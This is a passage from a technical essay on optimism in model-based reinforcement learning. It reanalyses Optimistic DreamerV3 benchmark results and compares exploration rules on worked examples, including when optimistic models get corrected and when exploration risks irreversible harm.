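| Private Eye | STORM | 116 (100) | 2,120 (100) |
| Freeway | DreamerV3 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Freeway | STORM | 0 (0) | 6.4 (0) |
| Acrobot Swingup Sparse, from sensor readings | DreamerV3 | 8.4 (1.5) | 34.6 (28) |
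| Acrobot Swingup Sparse, from images | DreamerV3 | 14.2 (0) | 38.6 (36) |
| Cartpole Swingup Sparse, from sensor readings | DreamerV3 | 664 (762) | 747 (784) |
| Cartpole Swingup Sparse, from images | DreamerV3 | 752 (757) | 796 (791) |

The clearest improvement is in the acrobot task, where a two-link pendulum has to swing upright. Both the median and average scores rose there, though they are still very low on a scale that ends at 1,000. In the two Atari games, the medians did not change, so the gains come from a minority of successful runs. Human players score about 69,600 in Private Eye. After much longer training, on 40 million samples, Optimistic DreamerV3 reached nearly twice DreamerV3's return in that game. In Montezuma's Revenge, another game that is hard to explore, it reached the same score as DreamerV3 with fewer samples.

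### Two games behind the Atari average

The main result comes from Atari100K, a set of 26 games with about two hours of play for each. Researchers usually convert the scores so that random play counts as 0% and human play as 100%. On this scale, Optimistic DreamerV3 averaged 152.68% and DreamerV3 97.45%, a gain of 55 percentage points.

Almost all of this gain comes from two games. In Krull, random play scores 1,598 and a human 2,666, so DreamerV3's mean of 8,320 converts to 629% and the optimistic version's 16,816 to 1,425%. Spread over 26 games, that difference adds 30.6 points to the overall average. Up N Down rises from 219% to 817% and adds 23.0 points. The other 24 games add only 1.6 points, and their average goes from 70% to 72%. The optimistic version had a higher mean score in 14 of the 26 games and a lower one in 11, and both versions scored zero in Freeway.

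The typical Krull run got worse. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst runs, fell from 8,737 to 7,213. If it averages the middle six of the ten runs, the two best must have averaged more than 55,000 for the mean of all ten to be 16,816. The improvement in Up N Down is much more reliable, since its interquartile mean rose from 14,107 to 69,470. With interquartile means for every game, the overall gain shrinks to about 15 points, and the other games combined show a loss without Up N Down.

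STORM improved from 75.90% to 80.68%, a gain of 4.8 points. Krull alone contributed 5.1 points, so the remaining games got slightly worse on average. These results support the claim that optimism helps in particular games, but are weak evidence that it helps across the whole set.

### From the theorem to the training run

Mete and colleagues present their method as a practical form of Kumar and Becker's, but it departs from the theorem in several ways, most obviously by keeping α constant. In the two-action example, a constant α of 0.0001 would cause very little lasting harm. If q were 0.5, the agent would waste only about one step in 8,700. But this α would also be slow to help, because the total weight would not reach 14 until step 140,000, and Atari100K allows only 100,000 actions. Kumar and Becker's conditions describe an infinite run and give little guidance for a short one. A weight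 of 0.0001/√t satisfies both conditions, yet the total would take about 20 billion steps to reach 14.

These numbers don't carry over directly to Dreamer, which rescales its advantages and balances several losses, but the experiments show that the size of α matters. On Cartpole Swingup Sparse, the agent performed poorly with α = 0.1, and Mete and colleagues conclude that the optimism should be mild. They also tested weights that decay over time. They think a constant α and one that falls as 1/√t are both probably too simple, and that a weight that adapts to the agent's experience might work better.

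A less visible difference is that the theorem uses V(p), the best return available in the model, while the practical loss uses the advantage of the current policy. Suppose the current policy takes the risky action with probability ε. Its return in the model is 0.6(1 − ε) + εq, so raising q raises this return by only ε times as much. The practical loss therefore has a weaker effect on the model's predictions for an action when the policy takes that action less often. By contrast, V(p) is the larger of 0.6 and q, so it is higher at q = 0.8 than at q = 0.25 even if the policy never takes the risky action.

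Switching to the gradient of V(p) wouldn't solve this. At q = 0.25, the safe action remains best after a slight increase in q, so that gradient is zero. Kumar and Becker's method avoids the problem because it compares whole models, including very different ones, whereas gradient training changes a model in small steps. The practical loss therefore works only if some imagined trajectories already reach reward, so that it can make them more frequent. This may be why Optimistic DreamerV3, like the original, scored zero in Freeway, though the experiments don't test this explanation.

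Mete and colleagues leave open whether their gradient-based method converges. They also report no measure of model accuracy, such as prediction error or the gap between predicted and true return. The agent may have scored higher because optimism led it to new experience that corrected the model. Or the policy may have learned faster because imagined trajectories reached rewards more often, as probably happened in Eysenbach and colleagues' grid experiment. Telling these explanations apart would require tracking the model's errors during training as well as the scores.

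## Ignorance and chance: one decision under several rules

Whether a reward bonus does lasting harm depends on its weight, how much data the agent has and what other actions are available. A single made-up decision is enough to compare such a bonus with the other rules described so far, and the arithmetic is simple enough to check on a calculator.

A safe action always gives a reward of 0.6. A risky one gives 1 if it succeeds and 0.1 if it fails, and it succeeds half the time, so its average reward is 0.55. The agent's goal is to maximize average reward, so it should take the safe action, which is better by 0.05. It is told the reward for each outcome but has to learn the probability of success. Suppose that exactly half of its n tries of the risky action so far have succeeded. Each rule gives the risky action a score, and the agent takes the risky action if the score is above 0.6.

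### A confidence bound on the average

By Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that exceeds the true average with at least 95% probability is

0.55 + 0.9 √( ln 20 / 2n ).

The factor 0.9 is the difference between the two payoffs, and 20 is 1 divided by the 5% chance of failure. The bound is 0.898 after 10 tries and 0.660 after 100. It first falls below 0.6 after 486 tries, so the agent switches to the safe action. By then the agent has lost about 24 units of reward. If it had continued for 10,000 tries, it would have lost 500.

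The bound is an optimistic estimate of the action's average payoff, which the agent doesn't know, and includes no assumption about luck on the next try. Unlike UCRL2's limits, it doesn't widen again while the agent isn't trying the action.

### A model weighted by return

The best model in the theory of Eysenbach and colleagues multiplies the probability of each outcome by its return. Here it gives success a probability of

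0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.909,

and predicts an average reward of 0.918. The number of tries doesn't appear in this calculation. An agent that plans with this model and the original reward takes the risky action forever and loses 0.05 each time.

The loss could be much larger. The model's prediction exceeds 0.6 whenever the true probability of success is above 1/9, although the risky action is worth taking only above 5/9. When the probability is just above 1/9, the risky action's true average is about 0.2, so the agent gives up almost 0.4 with every choice.

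The same model leads to the right decision under the log-reward objective, which penalizes unrealistic transitions. A success then counts as log(1 × 0.5/0.909) and a failure as log(0.1 × 0.5/0.091). Both equal log 0.55, which is less than log 0.6, so the agent chooses the safe action. The model's optimism is useful here because it exactly offsets the caution that the logarithm introduces. With an accurate model, the risky action's average log reward would be log √(1 × 0.1), or log 0.316, and the agent would turn it down for a certain reward of 0.4.

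However, the corrected objective gives the agent no reason to explore, so early bad luck can trap it just as it traps a greedy agent.

### An exponential objective

VMBPO's objective, with the weight of reward η set to 1, gives the risky action a score of

log( 0.5e¹ + 0.5e^0.1 ) = 0.648,

so the agent takes it, however large n is. The corresponding model puts the probability of success at 0.711 and the average reward at 0.740, and the penalty for departing from the true probabilities takes back only 0.092. The safe action wins only if η is below about 0.5.

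The exponential gives little weight to bad outcomes. Suppose a failure gives a reward of −10 instead of 0.1. The true average is then −4.5, but the score is still about 0.307, so the agent would prefer the gamble to a certain 0.3. However bad the failure, the score can't fall below 1 − log 2, which is about 0.307. This is why Levine warns that such policies can have disastrous results.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) and *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) both use Levine's remedy of fixing the transitions. Without this remedy, the bias can even grow during training. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) analyses a controller that gives cost more weight as its average cost falls, so it becomes more risk-seeking as it improves.

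### The same formula applied to ignorance

Exponential utility can also produce optimism that fades. In K-learning, an algorithm that O'Donoghue (2018) introduced in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, the agent applies it only to what it doesn't know. The method uses the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed payment that an agent values as much as an uncertain one. For exponential utility and an uncertain quantity X, this is

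(1/η) log E[ exp(ηX) ],

which for a Gaussian equals the mean plus η/2 times the variance. In VMBPO, X is the total reward that the agent will receive. In K-learning, it is the agent's uncertain estimate of an average, so the randomness of individual payoffs drops out.

O'Donoghue assumes that the variance of this estimate is at most about σ²/(n + 1). With σ = 0.45 and η = 1, the risky action scores 0.55 + 0.101/(n + 1), which is 0.601 after one try, 0.584 after two and 0.551 after 100. Under VMBPO, the corresponding variance term stays at 0.101.

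In K-learning's theoretical schedule, η grows roughly as √t over t steps instead of staying constant, so the bonus is proportional to √t/n. By step 10,000, η is about 82 in this example, but the bonus exceeds the 0.05 gap only if the agent has tried the risky action fewer than 165 times. The agent gives uncertainty increasing weight, but its losses per step shrink because trying an action reduces the uncertainty faster than η grows. O'Donoghue proves that regret, averaged over the agent's prior, grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

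A later version, from *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023), automatically sets η to the value that gives the lowest optimistic estimate of the best return. The agent is therefore no more optimistic than this family of bounds requires. If it has no uncertainty left, the same formulas can reduce to ordinary expected values.

These methods depend on separating uncertainty about the average payoff from the spread of individual payoffs. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) considers agents that learn a distribution of returns, and the spread of that distribution combines the two. A bonus proportional to that spread keeps favouring high-variance actions. In the example, the payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.45, so a bonus of more than 0.11 standard deviations would make the agent take the risky action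 forever.

To fix this, the paper reduces the bonus over time. With a bonus of 1/√t standard deviations, the risky action would lose its lead after 81 steps. But a schedule that depends only on time also removes optimism about actions the agent has hardly tried. *OVD-Explorer* (2023) points out that risk-averse agents, which avoid noise, explore too little, while optimistic ones may spend too long in noisy areas. It therefore rewards exploration and penalises noise separately.

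### A reward-biased fit

Reward-biased likelihood sets the probability of success q to the value that maximises the average log-likelihood of the data plus α times the best available return. The best return is the larger of 0.6 and 0.1 + 0.9q. A model with q = 0.5 fits the data best, and its best return is 0.6, from the safe action. A higher q fits less well but may give a higher best return.

With a constant α of 0.6, the criterion selects q = 0.626, which predicts an average reward of 0.664 for the risky action. The bonus rises by 0.038 and the fit worsens by 0.033, so the agent takes the risky action. More tries with the same success rate wouldn't change this. With α = 0.1, no higher q raises the bonus enough to make up for the worse fit, so the agent takes the safe action. The agent switches between the two actions at an α of about 0.51. If α falls as 1/√n, it is above this level only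 for the first three tries.

The table shows the risky action's score under each rule. The safe action always scores 0.6. Scores for the log-reward objective are converted back from logarithms.

| Rule | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding bound | 0.898 | 0.660 | 0.585 | 0.561 |
| Return-weighted model, original reward | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
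| Return-weighted model, log reward and charge | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Exponential of the reward, η = 1 | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Exponential of the estimated average, η = 1 | 0.559 | 0.551 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Reward-biased fit, α = 0.6 | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Reward-biased fit, α = 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Reward-biased fit, α = 1/√n | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

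The last three rows assume that every step in the record is a try of the risky action. Kumar and Becker's original rule also counts steps with the safe action, so an agent with a constant α of 0.1 keeps returning to the risky action and takes it in about 20% of steps. With α = 1/√t, it takes the risky action about 198 times in the first 10,000 steps.

Gradient training behaves differently. In a simplified version of the method that Mete and colleagues use, the reward term raises q only while the policy takes the risky action. With α = 0.1, q settles at 0.522, which gives a predicted reward of 0.570. That is below 0.6, so the agent switches to the safe action and the reward term stops affecting q. If α is above 0.25, an agent that starts with the risky action never switches.

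### When a lasting bias does harm

A small permanent bias may thus change no decisions at all. Let b(π) be the amount by which a model overestimates the return of policy π. If the agent chooses π over the truly best policy π⋆, then π must look at least as good in the model, which means that

J(p⋆, π⋆) − J(p⋆, π) ≤ b(π) − b(π⋆).

The agent can choose wrongly only if the difference in bias is at least as large as the true gap between the policies. In the gradient version with α = 0.1, the model overestimates the risky action by 0.02 and the safe one by 0, so the agent chooses correctly when the true gap is 0.05. If the safe action's reward were 0.56, the agent would choose wrongly, but would lose only 0.01 in reward each time.

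Optimism about chance rarely affects every action equally, because its effect depends on how much an action's outcomes vary. It adds nothing to the estimated value of an action with a guaranteed payoff and a lot to that of an action with a small chance of a large reward.

### Optimism as risk-seeking

An agent is risk-seeking if it prefers an uncertain payoff to a certain one with the same average. The exponential objective makes an agent risk-seeking, and one can also describe this as optimism, because for any payoff X,

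max over p̃ of { E_p̃[X] − (1/η) KL(p̃, p) } = (1/η) log E_p[ exp(ηX) ].

On the left, an optimist chooses a favourable distribution p̃ and incurs a penalty for departing from the accurate distribution p. On the right, an agent with accurate beliefs applies exponential utility. Both give the risky action 0.648 when η is 1, so an observer can't tell from their choices alone which description is correct.

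*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on this equivalence to help several agents cooperate. It applies the favourable distribution to the agents' actions and keeps the true transition probabilities. If an agent picks the safe and risky actions with equal probability, its score with η = 1 is 0.5753, barely above the true average of 0.575. The risky action is still valued at 0.55. If the agents' policies are deterministic, the optimism disappears, because any other action would incur an infinite penalty.

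This kind of optimism makes sense when the randomness comes from a partner who is still learning. Zhang and colleagues test it in a small grid where two agents each control one coordinate. The agents are penalised if one of them strays from the best position, so agents that maximise the average tend to settle for a safer but worse one, while optimistic agents mostly reach the best one. The agents can remove the partner's mistakes by learning to coordinate, so these mistakes are not a permanent feature of the environment.

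The evidence from a more realistic task is weaker. When two agents had to balance a ball on a table, the best optimistic version averaged 169.2 and ordinary decentralised learning averaged 167.1, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 4.1 over ten runs. The practical learning rule also assumes deterministic transitions. If transitions were random, it would average exponentials over the next states as well, and the agents would become optimistic about chance outcomes.

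### A preference or a mistaken belief

Risk-seeking can be a legitimate preference. If only a reward of at least 0.8 qualifies for a prize, the safe action has no chance of winning it and the risky one succeeds half the time. An agent trying to win the prize should take the risky action, even though that action's average reward is only 0.55. More data shouldn't change this choice, because the agent's estimates are already correct.

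*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies agents with such a preference. They maximise the average of the best outcomes, and the designer chooses what fraction of outcomes to count. In the example here, such an agent would take the risky action for any fraction below 90%. In the paper's grid environment, the most risk-seeking agents reached the maximum return of about 4.5 roughly one time in eight, but their average return was lower. An agent that counted nearly all outcomes averaged 2.6.

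An agent that wants the highest average and takes the risky action because its model predicts 0.918 is making an error of belief. Comparing predictions with results over many tries can reveal the error, since the model predicts success 91% of the time but the action succeeds only 50% of the time. The model is also unreliable for other purposes, such as estimating how often the action will fail. An agent that genuinely prefers risk can keep an accurate model and express the preference in its objective.

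Even a deliberate preference may have unintended consequences. O'Donoghue notes that exponential utility is the only kind, apart from plain expected value, for which the certainty equivalents of independent payoffs add up. With η = 1, a thousand tries of the risky action therefore score 648, compared with 600 for the safe action. Their actual total averages about 550, with a standard deviation of 14, and exceeds 600 in only about 1 in 4,500 cases. Few designers would want the risky action chosen a thousand times, though they might accept the same gamble once.

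An agent can also have a risk preference and explore optimistically, as long as the two remain separate. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) first moves a limited amount of probability in the estimated return distribution from the worst outcomes to the best possible one, then applies exponential utility to the result. If the limit is 0.1, the estimated probability of success in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.6. As the limit shrinks with more data, the estimate returns to 0.5 and the score of the risky action falls to 0.648. The agent still takes the risky action, which is the right choice given its preference.

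## When experience corrects an optimistic model

An agent that acts on an optimistic prediction also collects the evidence that could correct it. Whether the correction happens, and whether it does the agent any good, depends on five premises:

1. The highest return available in the model is at least the best true return.
2. The agent follows the policy that the model ranks first, so any overestimate shows up on the agent's real path.
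3. Training moves the model towards what the agent observes there.
4. The errors the agent runs into, added up over time, grow more slowly than the number of steps.
5. The agent survives its mistakes and can try again.

The middle three premises are enough to make optimism fade. If the agent tests its predictions, training corrects them, and new errors become rare, the predicted return of the agent's policy approaches its true return. But a greedy agent stuck on an inferior action also makes accurate predictions. The first and last premises connect accuracy to performance. If the predicted return never fell below the best true return, and the agent can still obtain the best policy's rewards, an agent whose predictions come true must be doing about as well as possible.

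### Optimism about the wrong action

A confidence set that contains the true model guarantees the first premise, because the planner can always choose the true model and its best policy. A reward gradient doesn't guarantee it, because it raises the predicted return of the actions the policy already takes in imagination, and those may not be the best ones.

Suppose the agent has been taking an action that gives a reward of 1 half the time. Another action has an average reward of 0.8, but bad luck has left the agent's estimate of it at 0.55. With an ordinary fit, a greedy agent values the first action at 0.5, so it switches to the second and discovers how good it is. If the fit includes a reward term with a constant weight of 0.5, which held the modelled probability of heads at 0.62 in the earlier coin example, the agent compares 0.62 with 0.55. It stays with the first action and gets 0.3 less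 reward per step on average. The optimism prevents exploration because it applies mainly to what the agent is already doing.

Kumar and Becker's criterion avoids this trap because the weight of its bonus shrinks relative to the data. The first action's value therefore returns to 0.5, and the agent switches actions.

### Why a large overestimate is hard to hide

Self-serving optimism often satisfies the second premise. Suppose imagined paths start in real states and follow the policy the agent is about to use. If the predicted return is too high, the model must get a transition wrong on at least one of these paths. Its predictions are accurate up to the first such error, so the real agent reaches that point as often as the imagined one, takes the same action and observes the true outcome.

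The regret decomposition for UCRL2 turns this into a limit on how well an overestimate can hide. Let d(s,a) be half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the next states. It is 0 if the model is right and 1 if the predicted outcomes never occur. If the rewards are known and the predicted rewards still to come always add up to between 0 and 1, then

J(p, π) − J(p⋆, π) ≤ E⋆[ Σₜ d(sₜ,aₜ) ],

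where E⋆ averages over the agent's real paths. An overestimate of 0.2 therefore requires at least 0.2 units of error per episode, on average, in places the agent really visits. This holds whatever caused the error.

The model of Eysenbach and colleagues made an error of this kind when it predicted that the puck would move by itself. Each time the real arm reaches out, the agent can see that the puck stays still until the arm touches it.

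A visible bias can still be hard to detect. The 0.2 could consist of one large error or of 100 errors of 0.002 each. For an outcome that occurs about half the time, an estimated probability is still typically off by 0.002 after 62,500 tries. A mild reward gradient that shifts many predictions slightly may therefore leave a bias that the agent encounters in every episode but needs a lot of data to measure.

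### Predictions the agent never tests

The argument assumes that the agent carries out the policy it has planned. However, an agent may have to learn from a fixed dataset, such as a hospital's past records, without trying anything itself. The planner still looks for the highest predicted return, but the agent can't test the prediction.

In the earlier example, one familiar route was worth 10 and each of 20 unfamiliar routes was worth 8. The model's errors had a standard deviation of 2, so about three of the unfamiliar routes look better than the familiar one. If each trip reveals a route's exact value, an agent that can explore tries those three, loses 2 units on each, and returns to the familiar route, for a total loss of about 6 units. An agent with a fixed dataset chooses the route with the highest prediction and loses about 2,000 units over 1,000 trips if the model is never updated. Exploration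 justifies the losses that optimism causes. Without it, there is little reason to accept them, and methods for fixed datasets usually lean towards pessimism.

A similar problem arises when an agent trains in imagination for a long time before it acts. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller learned entirely inside the model, so its failure appeared only when they tested it in the real game. Kieto noticed the collapses in his battle game because the policy played real games after every update. Long training between tests is riskier with a reward gradient, because each imagined update can raise the predicted return further while the real data stays the same. If a designer trains ten policies in a model and deploys only one, the predictions for the other nine remain untested.

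Hidden states make an optimistic model harder to correct, even for an agent that acts all the time. Suppose an agent must dig for years before it learns whether a mine is rich or poor, and until then it gets one sensor reading a day. The mine is poor. If the sensor is right 90% of the time, each reading favours the true model by an average of 1.76 units of log-likelihood. If the sensor is right only 51% of the time, the average is 0.0008, and the agent needs about 5,800 readings before the odds reach 100 to 1.

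A reward term that favours the rich mine by 0.001 per reading makes no practical difference with the good sensor. With the poor sensor, it outweighs the evidence however many readings are taken. Principled optimism also lasts much longer with the poor sensor, but it eventually fades.

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) studies optimism when rewards depend on states that the agent can't fully observe. The agent keeps a confidence set over both the dynamics and the functions that link histories to the hidden states, and chooses actions using the whole history. The general regret theorem assumes that shrinking these sets also controls the error in predicted value. The paper calls proving this assumption the core of the work for any particular algorithm, and proves it for its own, POR-UCRL. So besides shrinking the confidence sets, the data must also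 constrain the hidden features that affect the reward.

### When training works against the data

Self-serving optimism more often fails the third premise. In the maze described earlier, the open path has a true return of 10, and an agent that walks into the wall until time runs out gets −12. Let q be the modelled probability that one push takes the agent through the wall. The agent has pushed many times and never got through, so an ordinary fit sets q to 0.

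If training instead maximises the average log-likelihood plus 0.1 times the best return in the model, the best value of q is about 0.31. The agent then expects to get through the wall after a few pushes, for an average return of 15.5, so it ignores the open path and loses 22 units in every episode. A million more pushes would leave q at 0.31, because the reward term's total weight grows in proportion to the number of pushes recorded.

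If the total weight stays at 20 however much data the agent collects, the model favours the wall for 26 episodes and then the agent switches to the open path. The same reward gradient acts on the model in both cases, but when the total weight is fixed, the evidence eventually outweighs the gradient.

A model can also fail to fit the data because it lacks the capacity to represent them. Suppose it has to make the same prediction for two doors, one that always opens and one that is always locked. If the agent tries both equally often, the best fit gives each a 50% chance of opening. More data make that figure more precise, but the model remains optimistic about the locked door, even without a reward term. A reward term raises the shared prediction if the agent expects something valuable behind either door. Eysenbach and colleagues explain the moving puck in much the same way.

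### Errors that never run out

The fourth premise fails when the model is optimistic about chance outcomes. For a fair coin that pays 3 for heads and 1 for tails, the return-weighted model predicts an average payment of 2.5 instead of 2. With the original reward, it overestimates the total payment by 5,000 over the first 10,000 tosses and by the same amount over the next 10,000. A 95% Hoeffding bound on the average payment would overestimate the total by less than 500 over the first 10,000 tosses and by about 200 over the next 10,000.

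Optimism about what an agent doesn't know can also lose a lot of reward when there is too much it doesn't know. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example in which the agent sees one of N situations at each step and chooses between two actions. In the true model, the good action always gives a reward of 1/2 and the bad action always gives 0. Each of N other models matches the true model except in one situation, where it predicts a higher reward for the bad action than for the good one.

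Each time an optimistic agent meets a new situation, the data haven't yet ruled out the model in which the bad action is better there. The agent tries it and loses 1/2, and the result gives it no information about the other situations. With 1,000 situations, it loses 500 units before it stops making this mistake. In supervised learning, where the learner only predicts, the error with a finite set of candidates grows with the logarithm of their number, and the logarithm of 1,001 is only about 7. The optimistic agent loses so much because it has to correct each error separately, even though the true model stays in the confidence set throughout and the set shrinks correctly.

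The book's remedy is a condition on the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of situations and actions in which each can still surprise an agent that has seen all the earlier ones. In the example, this dimension grows with N. When it is small, a few observations constrain predictions almost everywhere, and optimistic methods have low regret. The decoupling condition in Agarwal and Zhang's theorem addresses the same problem.

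Unreachable states produce errors that never stop, even in a small environment. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, point out that such states are common because designers often list every combination of several variables' values as a state. In a standard taxi task, combining taxi position, passenger position and destination gives 500 states, 100 of which the taxi can never reach. In their simulations, the regret of UCRL, the family of algorithms that includes UCRL2, grew linearly on this task. UCRL learned normally when they removed the unreachable states.

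As described for UCRL2, the agent imagines that a state it has failed to reach gives a reward of 1 at every step, and further failed attempts never lower the predicted average reward. After N failed attempts, the confidence limits may still allow a probability of about c/N of reaching the state, for some constant c. The transition error shrinks as 1/N, but the expected wait grows as N, and so does the value of already being there, so the product of the error and the value stays about the same. The problem disappears when episodes have a known, fixed length H, because the imagined state can then add at most about H × c/N to the predicted return, which shrinks as N grows.

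For tasks without resets, Fruit and colleagues introduced TUCRL, which temporarily rules out some transitions to unvisited states once the agent has tried an action more than √(t/SA) times without reaching such a state. With S = 500 states and A = 6 actions, the threshold is about 18 tries at step t = 1,000,000. The threshold rises with time, so the algorithm occasionally allows these transitions again. Under TUCRL, regret grows as √T instead of linearly.

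They also prove that some of this loss is unavoidable. In their example, one action gives an average reward of 1/2 per step, and another has an unknown probability ε of leading to a state where the agent can earn 1 at every step. After n failures to reach that state, the agent can be 95% confident that ε is below about 3/n, but any positive ε would make the second action better in the long run. No algorithm can both find the better state reasonably quickly for every positive ε and keep its regret logarithmic when ε is 0.

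### When the true model is ruled out

A confidence set can briefly exclude the true model without much harm. Jaksch and colleagues show that, with high probability, UCRL2 loses at most √T in total reward during the episodes in which this happens. Their proof allows the set to be wrong at every step up to T^(1/4). In a run of a million steps, that is the first 31 steps, and the loss is at most 1,000 units of reward. After that, the set very probably contains the true model at every step. But this argument requires the true model to be among the candidates.

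If the model class doesn't contain the truth, the confidence set may exclude it permanently. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses this case. Let ζ be the typical error of the best approximation that the class allows. After k episodes of H steps, the bound on the total fitting error, measured as the root of the summed squares, contains the term

3√(kH) · ζ,

along with statistical terms that grow much more slowly with the amount of data. Dividing by √(kH) gives the typical error per observation. The statistical part tends to zero, but the limit on the error settles at 3ζ. The usual guarantee of optimism weakens to what the paper calls "near-optimism", in which the predicted return may fall somewhat short of the best true return.

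A designer can widen the confidence set to make up for this. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Surprise Bound* (2023), for example, modifies its confidence region to allow for target functions outside the class. But the part of the margin that covers the misfit can't shrink with more data. In the earlier choice between a safe action worth 0.6 and a risky one worth 0.55, a permanent margin of 0.06 would keep the risky action's score at 0.61 or higher. The designer has to accept either a predicted return that may be too low or some optimism that never fades. The harm from that optimism does stay in proportion to the misfit. In this example the agent loses 0.05 per step, which is less than the margin. A constant reward weight doesn't depend on how well the model class fits, so it leaves the harm without that proportion.

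Miscalibrated uncertainty can exclude the true dynamics even when the model class contains them. In the cart example for H-UCRL, the predicted position was 0.5, and an uncertainty of 0.4 let the planner consider outcomes beyond position 1, where the reward is. Suppose the predictions of an ensemble's networks are too similar, so the uncertainty is only 0.1 and the farthest position the planner can consider is 0.7. The planner then predicts no reward for a push, and the agent stays still. If a real push would have moved the cart to 1.2, the agent forgoes a net reward of 0.8 in every episode and never makes the observation that would reveal the mistake.

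Overstated uncertainty is easier to correct than understated uncertainty, because the agent acts on it and sees the result, whereas understating uncertainty keeps the agent away from the data it needs. Curi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that approximate versions of posterior sampling can also have too little variance and therefore explore too little. A reward gradient may have an advantage here because it doesn't depend on measured uncertainty. It could raise the predicted value of a push even when all the networks agree, provided that some imagined pushes already reach the reward.

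### Mistakes the agent can't repeat

UCRL2 assumes the best about actions it has never tried, so an agent that has never stepped off a cliff has a reason to do it once. The fall may make its model of the cliff much more accurate, but the agent can no longer use it.

The theorems assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. UCRL2's guarantee requires a finite diameter, meaning that the agent can reach every state from every other state. Jaksch and colleagues say this seems necessary for any interesting regret bound. Curi and colleagues return the system to a known starting state after every episode, which is easy in a simulator, but a real robot may break before it can be reset.

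Some measures of regret can hide the problem. Jaksch and colleagues compare the agent's rewards with those the best policy would have collected on its own path. They note that Strehl and Littman instead measured losses from the states the agent visits. By that measure, an agent at the bottom of the cliff loses nothing further, because no policy could do better from there.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this more lenient standard is dangerous. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from its current situation. An agent can therefore meet the standard even after making terrible mistakes.

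Their theorem assumes that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever, which they call the No Heaven assumption. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which they call incapacitated.

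The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying every sequence of actions. Suppose it stopped trying some sequence after n attempts, for any n. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which attempt n + 1 leads to maximal reward forever. The agent would miss that reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. Now suppose that one sequence has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time. The chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most about 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is at most about 0.004%. Because the attempts never end, the agent keeps facing this risk unless it loses access to the dangerous action.

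This optimism has no effective limit, because the data never exclude every favourable possibility. The theorem applies to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. One such agent, Inq, explores more when it expects to learn more, and is strongly asymptotically optimal if its planning horizon is bounded (*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, 2019). A slightly weaker theorem covers agents that reach the standard only on average over time, including a form of posterior sampling. Neither theorem applies directly to UCRL2 or H-UCRL, whose guarantees cover much narrower classes of environment. But Cohen and colleagues say it is well known that agents designed for low regret in recoverable environments fall into traps in environments that have them.

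An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up exploration at some point. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it gives 0 forever. At the start, trying the second action once is worthwhile because it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries again at step 100 and still gets 0, the chance that the action will ever give 1 drops to 1 in 103. A further try then has a value of at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent stops. It may miss a reward of 1 forever, but it no longer takes a risk for every possibility it can't rule out.

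Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn a lot. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. The mentor has to be trustworthy enough not to cause the disaster, but doesn't have to be an expert.

Information from a mentor or from other agents' accidents would correct principled optimism before the agent takes the risk itself, but it may not correct self-serving optimism. Suppose reliable records show that a mountain path has a 5% risk of a fall. A fall gives a return of 0.01, and a safe crossing gives 1. A return-weighted model trained on these records estimates the risk at 0.05% and predicts an average return of 0.9995, although the true average is 0.9505. If the agent plans with the original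 reward, it will choose the path over a safe route worth 0.97.

### Comparing the two kinds directly

The experiments on these methods mostly test whether optimism raises scores, and they provide little evidence on whether experience corrects the two kinds of optimism differently. Mete and colleagues compare their optimistic agents with ordinary DreamerV3 and STORM. They also cite earlier studies in which reward-biased likelihood beat confidence bounds and posterior sampling on small problems. But in the theory behind reward-biased likelihood, the bonus shrinks relative to the data, so those studies mainly compare different forms of principled optimism.

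Their closest test compared constant and decaying reward weights on Cartpole Swingup Sparse, with five random seeds. It measured only scores, and the task's simulated physics are deterministic, so the task is poorly suited to detecting the permanent optimism about chance outcomes that a constant weight can produce.

A direct comparison would need four versions of the same agent, with the same network and planner:

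- one with an ordinary predictive model;
- one with a reward term of constant weight;
- one with a reward term whose weight falls as 1/√t;
- one with hallucinated actions, limited by an ensemble's uncertainty.

The researchers should tune the three optimistic versions so that they overestimate returns by about the same amount early in training. Otherwise, differences in the results might only reflect how optimistic each agent was at the start. One task should have deterministic dynamics and a distant reward. A second should have rewards that depend heavily on chance. In a third, the agents should use a network too small to represent the dynamics.

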